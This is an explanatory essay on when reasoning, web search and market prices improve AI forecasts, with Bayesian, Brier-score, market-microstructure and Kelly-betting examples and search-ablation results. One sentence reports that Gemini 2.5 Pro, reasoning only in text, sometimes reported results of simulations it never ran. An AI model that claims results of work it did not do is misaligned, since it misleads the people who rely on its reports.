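Written reasoning gives a language model more steps for such work. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a longer input gives the model more material to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can build on it when producing the next word. When the experimenters erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of competition mathematics problems the models solved fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

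*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes a test closer to forecasting. The researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, using made-up names so that facts learned in training would not help. The model chose experiments, saw the results and gave a probability for each class. Its prompt contained the prior and every likelihood, so the correct posterior followed from Bayes' rule.

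Without reasoning, all five models gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than exact Bayesian inference did. With reasoning, the three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the correct posterior, and one, Gemma 4 31B, matched exact Bayesian inference throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. The models also typically kept checking a correct answer for thousands more tokens, which could not improve it.

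In a harder version, the likelihoods had no formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly, but when it could only reason in text, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could execute Python code, it matched exact Bayesian inference. Running code added no evidence about the protein, but it provided computation that the model could not do well by writing more text.

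### Recalling what the weights contain

A model holds some of its evidence in its weights and can't always retrieve it on demand. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model that knows Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club should also be able to say which famous band played its first gig there.

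The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It might also help a forecaster recall, for example, how often regulators approve drugs of a certain type. But the weights contain nothing from after training, so thinking could not have recovered the Bank of Korea's split vote if the vote took place later.

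Recalling facts through reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes part of the benefit of reasoning to models writing down related facts, which makes the right answer easier to retrieve. When a model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, a forecaster that has read one journal's report on the drug could write, from a false memory, that a second journal agreed, and wrongly raise its probability from 0.63 to 0.87.

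### Proofs and forecasts

How much thinking can achieve depends on how far the evidence determines the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling on the reliability of any model as the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input could resolve:

ceiling = I(input; answer) / H(answer)

For a proof or a sum, the ceiling is 1 because the problem statement determines the answer. Every error is a reasoning error, which more thinking could in principle remove. For the drug, the ceiling is 0.27 after one journal and 0.45 after two.

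Majumdar divides the rest into a gap that more context would close and a gap that comes from taste, such as what makes a story good. Forecasts can have another kind of gap. If the regulator's reviewers have not decided, no document contains the answer yet, and some uncertainty will remain until they do.

The Brier score separates these cases neatly. Let q be the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the evidence in hand, and r the probability that the forecaster states. Then

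expected Brier score = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

More reasoning can reduce only (r − q)², the penalty for misusing the evidence. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance and missing facts, and only new evidence can be expected to reduce it.

Arithmetic mistakes, neglected base rates and misread resolution rules (the conditions under which a question counts as yes) all add to (r − q)². In the drug example, a forecaster with reports from both journals might average their verdicts instead of multiplying the odds, and so stay at 0.63. A forecaster with one report might ignore the base rate of 0.30 and start from 0.50. Before any search, a forecaster might overlook the words "this year" and estimate the chance that the regulator will ever approve the drug, say 0.60.

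| Mistake | Stated | Correct | Added to Brier score | Effect on the distributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging two reports | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.058 | Misses an order worth $1,730 |
| Ignoring the base rate | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.028 | Places an order that loses $680 on average |
| Misreading the deadline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.090 | None |

The arithmetic mistake worsens the score by more than the 0.039 that a second journal improves it on average, so an agent prone to this mistake should check its sums before it searches again. The misread deadline worsens the score the most but costs the distributor nothing, because the distributor would not order at either 0.60 or 0.30.

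The models' mistake about the Panama Canal's cap increased (r − q)². The album question was hard because of missing facts, which contribute to q(1 − q) instead.

### The value of another step of thought

Thinking takes time and money, so a forecaster needs a way to decide when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the usual approach to 1968 work by Matheson, who adapted Howard's value of information, and by I. J. Good, who wanted to control how far a chess program searches. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, in a 1991 book.

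The theory treats a computation like a search whose result the agent doesn't know yet. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the central formula. If α is the action that currently looks best and α′ is the action that will look best after the computation, then

value of computation = E[U(α′) − U(α)] − cost of the time taken

where U is the payoff of an action, as estimated after the computation. The agent should keep running whichever computation has the highest value until every value is negative, and then take the action that looks best.

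Suppose the distributor's forecast is 0.63, so it does not plan to order. It thinks checking its reasoning has a 10% chance of raising the forecast to 0.87, a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.39, and an 80% chance of leaving it unchanged. Only a rise would change the decision, and ordering would then have an expected gain of $1,700, so the check is worth 10% of that, or about $170. A language model can do the check for far less. At a forecast of 0.30, the same check would be worth nothing, because a rise of that size would not be enough to change the decision.

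The forecasts that further reasoning might produce have to average to the current forecast, just as the possible results of a search do. A forecaster who expects further thought to raise its probability should raise it now.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. When the evidence is fixed, perfect information means knowing what an ideal reasoner would conclude from it. If the check above would settle that, perfect information is worth $170, so at $1 a step the distributor's best policy runs at most 170 steps on average.

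A rule that continues only if the next step is worth taking on its own often stops too early, because it can take several steps to change a decision, just as the distributor needed two journals. But when the rule does recommend another step, Hay and colleagues show that the best policy does too. Working out the best policy is usually impractical. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem and takes time itself, so practical systems use simple rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks.

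### Averaging repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, because it picks its words partly at random. Averaging the answers cancels some of this variation. Let each run's error be the gap between its forecast and the correct posterior. Suppose that the errors average to zero across many questions, have variance σ², and have correlation ρ between any two runs on the same question. The mean of n runs then has error variance

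σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This variance is also the average amount that reasoning errors add to the Brier score. With σ² = 0.04, a typical run is off by about 20 percentage points, and with ρ = 0.5 the results are:

| Runs | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0.020 |

Half of the variance comes from errors that every run shares, such as a misleading page or a wrong belief in the weights, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The other half comes from errors that differ between runs, and averaging divides it by the number of runs. The second run reduces the variance by 0.010, the fifth by 0.001 and the tenth by about 0.0002. Five runs would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.008 if the errors were independent, but only to 0.037 if their correlation were 0.9.

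An agent can therefore gain more by making the runs less alike than by adding more of them. It could word the question differently or use a second model. The errors may still be correlated. In the Panama Canal case, three of the four models made much the same mistake.

Averaging forecasts also doesn't combine the evidence behind them. Suppose two runs search separately, one finds the first journal's report, the other finds the second's, and each forecasts 0.63. The average is 0.63, but a forecaster with both reports should be at 0.87. Runs that find different evidence should therefore pass their findings to a final run that reads all of them. If the runs read the same documents, little is lost by passing on only their forecasts.

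### Testing whether a model has exhausted its evidence

If more thinking can remove only reasoning errors, knowing when none are left would be useful. But nobody knows the correct posterior for real questions, so a test can show that a model could still infer more from its evidence, but cannot prove that it has inferred everything it could.

Comparing short and long attempts is a poor test of whether more reasoning helps, because models tend to think longer about harder questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes assigning the reasoning budget at random while keeping the model and the question the same. If scores improve as the budget grows, the model left evidence unused at the smaller budgets. If scores level off, either the model has already used all the evidence or it can't make use of more text. The second could happen when a model needs a tool, as Gemini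 2.5 Pro needed a way to run code for the harder protein problem.

Running the agent repeatedly over the same documents is an easier way to check its reasoning on a single question. In the example above, a forecast would typically differ from the average of many runs by about 14 percentage points. Variation that large means some runs are using the evidence badly. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the runs are using it well, because they may share an error.

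Asking related questions can expose errors that repeating the same question misses. If an agent gives one outcome a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative 0.50, someone could sell it contracts on both for $1.10 and pay out only $1. Filbry and colleagues looked for such contradictions in three models' forecasts of real future events. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, most combinations of model and probability rule produced contradictions in more than half of cases. When they asked them in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that contradicts itself could improve at least one of its forecasts without further search.

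*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's starting forecast predicts how its reasoning will change that forecast. A Bayesian's starting forecast wouldn't predict the change, because the expected change is always zero. The researchers had another model read the probability implied at each stage of the reasoning, then measured the slope of the changes against the starting forecasts. In 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, high starting forecasts tended to rise relative to low ones. On forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037 per step. If that continued for ten steps, the gap between forecasts that began at 0.30 and 0.80 would grow from 0.50 to about 0.72 with no new evidence.

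The setups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. A model that never changes its forecast has a slope of zero, so a zero slope would not show that a model had used its evidence well.

Researchers can also give the same documents to a stronger model. If it forecasts better, the weaker model may have missed something in the documents, or the stronger model may know more from training. Invented worlds like the protein task rule out the second explanation, but they are much tidier than the questions forecasters face.

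## Why market prices limit what research can earn

An agent can often see a market price before it searches, and the price changes what the search is worth. Suppose a prediction market contract pays $1 if the regulator approves the drug this year, and it trades at 30 cents. The trade journal then reports that the reviewers are satisfied. Traders read the report, and the price rises to 63 cents, matching the correct posterior of 63%.

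If an agent ignores the market and starts from 0.30, finding the report moves its forecast to 0.63 and improves its expected Brier score by 0.11. An agent that has seen the price already starts at 0.63, so the report adds nothing. If that agent treats the report as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four, it counts the report twice and arrives at 0.87, which worsens its expected score by 0.058.

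### Forecasting against a correct price

Suppose the market price equals the probability that ideal use of all the available evidence would support. Any departure from the price is then a misuse of evidence, and a forecast that differs from it by d has an expected Brier score that is worse by d². An agent whose runs typically miss the price by 20 percentage points scores 0.04 worse than the price, and averaging five runs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces that gap only to 0.024. The extra runs only bring the agent closer to the price, which it could have copied without doing any research.

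Real prices contain errors too, so an agent might do better by averaging its own estimate with the price. If the two errors are independent, each estimate should get a weight inversely proportional to its error variance. Suppose the price typically misses the correct posterior by 5 points and the agent by 15. The agent's estimate should then get a weight of 10%, and the average would improve on the price by 0.00025 in expected Brier score. If more research cut the agent's typical miss to 10 points, the gain would be 0.0005, still too small to detect in a test on a few hundred questions.

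Evidence is worth much more when other traders haven't yet found it and traded on it, because the price doesn't reflect it. If no trader has checked the second journal, checking it when the price is 0.63 improves the expected score by 0.080.

### Why prices cannot reflect everything

Traders have to spend money to find evidence, and they will do so only if they can earn it back. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a model of this problem. One risky asset pays

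u = θ + ε

where θ is the part that research can uncover and ε is the part that nobody can know in advance. Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ. Traders who don't pay see only the price. All traders start out alike and dislike risk to the same degree. The supply of the asset also varies at random, for reasons unrelated to its value, and nobody observes the supply directly. Economists call this kind of variation noise.

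Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up. Uninformed traders know this and try to infer θ from the price, but a high price could also come from a small supply. What they can extract is θ plus an error with variance

(aσ_ε²/λ)² σ_x²

Here a measures risk aversion, σ_ε² is the variance of ε, σ_x² is the variance of supply per trader, and λ is the share of traders who are informed. The error shrinks as λ rises.

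Price informativeness is the share of the variance in θ that the price alone explains. It equals ρ², the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 if it reveals θ exactly.

Traders keep switching to research as long as it is profitable. Each new informed trader reduces the gain for the others, because everyone can learn more from the price and more informed traders are competing for the same profits. They stop switching when the gain from research equals its cost.

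To find that point, compare the risk that each kind of trader faces. An informed trader is still uncertain about ε, with variance σ_ε². An uninformed trader who reads the price faces a variance of σ_ε² + (1 − ρ²)σ_θ², where σ_θ² is the variance of θ. Grossman and Stiglitz assume normally distributed payoffs and an exponential utility function, and prove that the two kinds of trader do equally well when

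e^(ac) × √[σ_ε² / (σ_ε² + (1 − ρ²)σ_θ²)] = 1

The first factor is the burden of paying for research and the second is the benefit of facing less risk. Write n for σ_θ²/σ_ε², the ratio of what research can uncover to what it can't. Squaring and rearranging gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The left side is the share of θ's variance that the price does not explain. This share is larger when research costs more, when traders are more risk-averse, and when research uncovers less.

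For a numerical case, let θ and ε each have a standard deviation of $1, so n = 1, and let a = 0.001 per dollar. Someone with that risk aversion would pay about $5 to avoid a coin flip for $100. Let supply per trader have a standard deviation of 100 units. Then

| Cost of research | Price informativeness | Share of traders who do research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 0.99 | 99% |
| $50 | 0.89 | 29% |
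| $100 | 0.78 | 19% |
| $200 | 0.51 | 10% |
| $350 | 0 | 0% |

When research costs $50, the market price leaves out 10.5% of what research could uncover, which is just enough to make the research worth $50. A trader who does the research ends up no better off than one who doesn't. The formula applies only to costs between about $5, below which everybody does the research, and $347, above which nobody does.

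The formula does not include the amount of noise. If supply varied twice as much, uninformed traders would at first learn less from the price, so research would become more profitable and more traders would do it. At a research cost of $50, the share of informed traders would rise from 29% to 58%, and the price would end up exactly as informative as before.

Without noise, the price would reveal θ exactly as soon as anyone had researched it. Each informed trader could then stop paying for research and do just as well by reading the price, so all of them would stop. But if nobody did research, the price would reveal nothing and any trader could profit by paying for research, so neither situation is stable. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a competitive market cannot have fully informative prices if information is costly, and that it instead has what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium."

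They also show that there is little trading when almost everyone or almost no one is informed, because traders then hold nearly the same beliefs. Low trading volume is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean that almost everyone has checked whether the price is right or that almost no one has.

The formula can't give exact figures for a prediction market, because a contract that pays $1 or nothing does not have a normally distributed payoff. Traders may also research past the break-even point. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) notes that traders in several laboratory experiments tended to buy too much information. If that also happens in real markets, the last researcher to arrive earns less than the research costs.

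### How trading gives information away

A trader can profit from private information only by trading on it, and trading moves the price. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) models a market with one insider, who knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the combined order from both and set the price to the asset's expected value given that total.

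Suppose the value of a share has a standard deviation of $20 and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the insider knows that the share is worth $10 more than the current price, the best order in a single auction is 500 shares. On average, that order raises the price by $5, so the insider earns $5 on each share, or $2,500 in total. An insider who bought more would earn less, because the larger order would raise the price of every share.

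In general, one auction puts half of the insider's private information into the price, in the sense that the remaining variance of the value is half what it was. The insider's average profit is

½ × σ_v × σ_u

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the value and σ_u that of the noise traders' orders. Here it is $10,000. If noise trading doubled, the insider could trade twice as much with the same effect on the price, and the average profit would double to $20,000. The same piece of research is therefore worth more in a busy market.

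With many auctions, the insider spreads the trades out, and information enters the price gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, it enters at a constant rate, and by the end the price reflects everything the insider knew. The insider can trade gradually only because no one else has the information. If two agents had found the same page, each would have a reason to trade before the other.

*Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) lets the insider choose how much to learn, at a cost proportional to mutual information, as in Sims's theory of attention. The insider buys a more precise signal when information costs less, or when noise trading is more volatile and so hides the insider's orders better. How much a trader should research therefore depends on the market as well as the question.

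### Why a willing counterparty is evidence

Every trade also needs someone on the other side, who may have done research too. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example with two bettors and five possible clues. Each bettor learns only part of the truth about which clue occurred:

| Clue | Chance of clue and yes | Chance of clue and no | First bettor learns | Second bettor learns |
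| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The example is a $1 bet that the first bettor wins on yes and the second on no. If clue 3 occurs, the first bettor knows only that the clue is 3 or 4, which makes yes twice as likely as no. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes no twice as likely as yes. If neither thinks about the other, both accept, and each expects to gain 33 cents from the other.

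Careful bettors would also consider what they can infer from the other's acceptance. The second bettor would refuse after learning that the clue is 1, because yes is then very likely. So if the first bettor has learned "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the clue must be 2. No is then three times as likely as yes, so the first bettor should refuse. By the same argument, the second bettor should refuse after learning "4 or 5". Both would then accept only when the clue is 3, where yes and no are equally likely and each bettor's expected profit is zero. Any dislike of risk would stop them from making that bet.

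Milgrom and Stokey prove this generally. If traders have already made every trade that suits their needs, agree on how to interpret evidence, and all know that the others are rational, then new private information gives them no reason to trade.

Real traders don't meet these conditions, but the reasoning still matters for an agent deciding whether to trust its own forecast. Suppose an agent has found the first journal's report, puts the drug's chances of approval at 0.63, and sees someone offering the contract at 58 cents. Half of such sellers sell for unrelated reasons. The other half have checked the second journal and sell only if it printed no report. A seller will therefore offer the contract in 60% of cases where the drug is approved and 90% of cases where it isn't. Seeing the offer multiplies the agent's odds of approval by two thirds, which lowers its forecast to 0.53. Buying at 58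 cents then has an expected loss of about 5 cents, instead of the 5-cent gain the agent first calculated.

One objection is that information reaches the price only if informed traders trade on it. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) argues that Milgrom and Stokey avoid this problem only by assuming that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. Kyle's model explains how prices form, but only because it includes noise traders, who lose money on average and so pay for the insider's research.

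### How much an edge is worth

An agent that does find a wrong price has an edge like that of the gambler in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which calculates how fast the gambler's money can grow. The gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before betting closes, sometimes with errors. Staking everything on every game would maximise expected wealth but eventually lead to ruin, so the gambler instead stakes the share of capital that maximises the capital's long-run growth rate.

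For a contract with price m and true probability p above m, that share is (p − m)/(1 − m), and the growth in the logarithm of capital per bet is

g = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − m)]

Statisticians call this quantity the divergence between the true probability and the price. If the true probability is 0.55 and the price is 0.50, the gambler stakes 10% of capital and g is 0.0050. Fees reduce it quickly, because they raise the price that the gambler effectively pays:

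| Price including fees | Share of capital staked | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.0050 | 140 |
| 0.51 | 8% | 0.0032 | 220 |
| 0.52 | 6% | 0.0018 | 380 |
| 0.53 | 4% | 0.0008 | 860 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so an edge half as large is worth about a quarter as much. For a trader with $1,000, a 5-point edge is worth about $5 per bet before fees. If only one question in ten offers such an edge, the trader can spend at most about 50 cents researching each question.

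Fees can also make small amounts of information worthless again. Without fees, a trader whose forecast equals the price is indifferent between buying and selling, as the distributor is at 0.70, so any new evidence has some value. But the weak journal described earlier would move such a trader's forecast from 0.30 to only 0.34 or 0.26. If trading costs 5 cents a contract, neither result justifies a trade, so the journal is worth nothing.

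These growth rates assume that the trader knows the true probability. If the trader bets on a forecast r instead, the growth rate of capital is the divergence between truth and price minus the divergence between truth and r. Capital therefore grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. The agent that counted the drug report twice would stake 65% of its capital at 63 cents and would lose about 17% of its capital per bet over a series of such bets.

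Kelly also proved that a private source of information raises the growth rate by its mutual information with the outcome. The first journal provides 0.24 bits of information about the drug. A gambler who bet on a series of drugs, reading such a journal each time before the price moved, would double their money about every four bets. Once the price reflects the report, the growth rate is zero.

### Markets that pay for information directly

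In some prediction markets, the operator pays for information, so the market doesn't need noise traders. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker always quotes a price, and anyone can trade until the price reaches a level they choose. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that a trader who cares only about expected profit in the current round will move the price to their own posterior. The trader's expected profit is then β times the divergence in Kelly's formula, where β is a dollar amount the operator sets. According to *Evidence Markets* (2026), the operator can lose at most β times the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

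With β at $1,000, the operator of a yes-or-no market that opens at 0.50 can lose at most $693. A trader who correctly moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 earns $5 on average. In the drug market, if the price starts at 0.30, the first trader to check the journal earns $164 on average, and the next trader to check it earns nothing. The first trader to check the second journal earns $112.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev study such a market when traders can pay for extra signals between trades. In their main example, the price gets stuck. An asset is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 3/8 each for 1 and 2 and 1/8 each for 0 and 3. One trader knows whether the value is even or odd, and the other knows whether it is one of the middle two. Together they could identify the value exactly, but each expects 1.5 whatever they have learned, so the price stays at 1.5 even though the asset is never worth that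 amount.

Suppose the first trader now buys a signal that always appears if the value is 0 and appears half the time otherwise. If the value is 0, the signal lowers the first trader's estimate to 1.2. The second trader sees the price move, works out that the value must be 0, and profits by moving the price to 0, without buying any information.

As information gets cheaper, a poll of the traders improves gradually, but the market price improves in a jump. Above a certain cost, nobody buys a signal, and the price is no more accurate than the poll. Just below that cost, one trader starts to buy, and the price becomes exactly right. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if an asset pays a different amount in every possible state of the world, information that is cheap enough always makes the price correct in equilibrium, whoever the traders are.

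Ordinary yes-or-no contracts can fall outside this result, because many different states lead to the same payment. Suppose two traders could settle the question by pooling what they know, but each alone puts the chance of yes at 0.98. With β at $1,000, knowing the answer for certain would be worth about $98 to either of them. If a decisive check costs $100 and no cheaper signal is worth buying, the price stays at 0.98. Cheaper checks would shrink this problem but not remove it, since the traders could still get stuck at 0.999. The problem arises only when all the traders agree on a probability while holding different evidence, which may be rare.

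### Prices without noise traders

Grossman and Stiglitz's model needed noise to keep prices from revealing everything. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that this was because they chose an exponential utility function. With that function, the size of a trader's position depends on log odds, so the price combines log odds, which is also how Bayes' rule combines independent evidence. With other common utility functions, the price combines traders' beliefs differently. For example, if traders follow Kelly's rule and ignore what they could learn from the price, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. This price leaves out some of the evidence, as does an average of forecasts from separate runs.

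In one of Breugem's examples, three groups of traders each have one signal. Two of the signals each support a probability of 0.88, and the third supports 0.12. The combined evidence supports 0.88, but if the traders rely only on their own signals, the price is 0.65. If they also learn from the price, it rises only to 0.79. Trade continues and research still has positive value, even though no one trades at random.

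The paper is a preliminary draft, and its conclusion depends on which equilibrium the traders reach, because the model also has an equilibrium in which the price is fully revealing. Breugem argues that the partly revealing equilibrium is the natural limit as noise shrinks to zero, but assumes the continuity this argument needs. The missing information also shrinks as traders become more risk-averse. In this example, it falls from 8.8% of the variation in the combined evidence to 1.6% when risk aversion is eight times as high.

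### Where research can still pay

The first trader to do research can earn the most in a young market. In the numerical case above, a trader would pay up to $347 to learn θ when nobody else had, but only $50 once 29% of traders had. The reward also depends on how much others trade. An agent that correctly finds a 10-cent pricing error but can buy only 500 contracts earns $50 before fees. Many Polymarket contracts are thinly traded, so research on them can improve a forecast a great deal and still earn very little.

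Private information keeps its value longer than public information because rivals can't look it up. *ForesightFlow* (2026) concludes from case studies that prices on decentralised prediction markets do not reflect everything insiders know, which leaves insiders room to profit. A search agent usually lacks this information and is at a disadvantage. In the album case, the wide gap between the traders' price and the projections on the web was a sign that the agent was missing information.

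Some evidence is public but hard to use, such as a long legal filing or a resolution rule that excludes most outcomes. The cost c in Grossman and Stiglitz's model can include the cost of reading and reasoning, so an agent that does this work for less than other traders has an advantage. At the equilibrium where research costs everyone else $50, a trader who could do it for $1 would gain $49. If every trader could do it for $1, all of them would. The price would then become 99% informative, and each trader would gain only about $4. Cheaper language models therefore help a trader most while rivals don't use them.

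Reading faster helps in the same way, but delaying a trade to do extra research can lose more profit than the research adds. An agent that finds the first journal's report while the price is still 0.30 earns 33 cents on each contract it buys. If it checks the second journal before trading and the price reaches 0.63 in the meantime, it earns an average of 28 cents per contract, buying if there is a second report and selling if there isn't. It would earn more by trading on the first report at once and checking the second journal afterwards.

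People who use forecasts without trading can read the market price for free, so they calculate the value of research differently. The distributor can see the market price of 0.63 without opening the first journal. Based on that price, the distributor would not yet order the drug, and checking the second journal is worth $1,000. This value comes from the distributor's own business, so limits on how many contracts a trader can buy don't reduce it.

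Many questions have no market price, including most questions about a single firm or project. Anyone who wants a forecast on one of them has to pay for the research directly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies how to design the payment when the buyer can't see what the forecaster learns. The buyer announces a scoring rule, and the forecaster decides whether to pay a fixed cost for a signal. If the buyer offers K dollars times one minus the Brier score, checking the journal improves the expected score by 0.067, so a risk-neutral forecaster will pay $10 for the search only if K is at least about $150. If the drug had a market whose price already reflected the journal, the forecaster could copy the price and collect the same payment without searching.

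## Experiments that switch search on and off

The most direct way to measure the value of search is to have a model forecast the same questions with and without it. The first such experiments had conflicting results.

### Early results

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, all opened after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the search queries, including some for sub-questions such as a candidate's campaign finances, and two news services returned articles from before the forecast date. A cheaper model discarded the irrelevant articles and summarised the rest, and GPT-4 read the 15 most relevant summaries. Its Brier score was 0.206 without the news and 0.186 with it. The combined human forecasts from the same sites scored 0.149, so the news closed about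 a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the human forecasts.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve models 31 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They tested GPT-4 with and without Bing search, and the two versions' scores did not differ significantly. But 31 questions are too few to detect a gain like the one that Halawi and colleagues measured. In the drug example, the benefit of checking one journal varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.22. With that much variation, the average benefit over 31 questions would have a standard error of 0.04, twice that gain.

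The other early null result had a much larger sample. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, reused the retrieval system that Halawi and colleagues had built and tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about events that had not yet happened. They reported that news "did not improve performance." In the pairs below, the two prompts differ only in whether they include news:

| Model | Question set | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
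| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 that people also answered | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 200 that people also answered | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 1,000 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | All 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.139 |

The same retrieval system that improved GPT-4's score by 0.020 in one test made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score worse by 0.020 in the other.

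News had little chance to improve forecasts in the second test. Half of the score came from questions that Karger and colleagues generated from data series, such as whether a chess player's rating will rise, and news articles are seldom relevant to those. For the other half, the prompt already contained the crowd's forecast. While one of those questions was open, the researchers scored each model by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast, so a model could do well by repeating the number in its prompt. A model that moved away from that number because of news lost points during that time, even if the crowd was wrong.

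Later experiments differed in search quality, question type, and whether the model could see the price. These differences explain most of the disagreement in results.

### The quality of the search

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from an AI lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents using OpenAI's o3 model research each question separately. A supervisor model then runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a final formula pushes the forecast away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge. To isolate the effect of search, the researchers left out the supervisor and the formula.

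The experiment used 498 forecasts from the set of questions people had also answered and compared two commercial search services. In a fixed search, the model wrote three queries and then read the results. In an adaptive search, it could read the results of each query before choosing the next.

| Search | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed | 0.1217 |
| Service B, adaptive | 0.1182 |
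| Service A, fixed | 0.1174 |
| Service A, adaptive | 0.1140 |

Switching from service B to service A improved the score by about 0.004 whichever method the model used. Switching to adaptive search improved it by about 0.003 whichever service the model used, so the two gains were roughly additive. Alur and colleagues suspect that service B did worse because its typical page contained little relevant text, while service A answered the query directly. The theory of sequential search predicts the advantage of adaptive search.

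The weakest search, which was also the most similar to the fixed search in the early null result, produced a gain of only 0.001. The comparison was reported without margins of error, so a gain that small could be chance. Murphy dropped 4.6 Brier Index points without search, which suggests that more recent agents may depend on it more heavily.

Search can also fail when the answer is public. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked models about 100 events that had ended before the models' training cutoffs, then added pages that a search model had found. The pages improved the answers on some events, but often worsened them on the events that the models recalled worst. Answers about a precise figure, such as a politician's approval rating on a given day, worsened most, probably because the pages contained several similar numbers and dates and the models picked the wrong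 ones.

### Whether the forecaster can see the price

Among the 498 forecasts were 76 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, Alur and colleagues tested every combination of search and price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Model with neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Model with the price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
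| Model with both | 0.075 |

They conclude that a visible price greatly reduces the effect of search, because showing the price closed 42% of the gap between the model with neither price nor search and the model with search only. But in their own results, search improved the score by 0.031 when the model could not see the price and by 0.028 when it could, so the price reduced the effect of search only slightly.

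If these prices had already reflected the public evidence, search would have added nothing to them. Most of the 76 questions came from sites where forecasters don't stake real money, so their forecasts may have left out much of that evidence. The sample is also small.

The model that saw the price but could not search was less accurate than the price itself. The price was already a good forecast, and the model moved away from it without new evidence.

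On busier markets, the price was harder to beat. The researchers collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and forecast each one at five dates. Their full system scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111. They then fitted a weighted average of the two, which gave the system a weight of one third and the price two thirds. It scored 0.106 on markets left out of the fitting.

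If the two sets of errors are independent, these figures imply that the price was typically about 12 percentage points away from the correct probability and the system about 17. Although less accurate, the system's forecasts still contained information that the price did not reflect.

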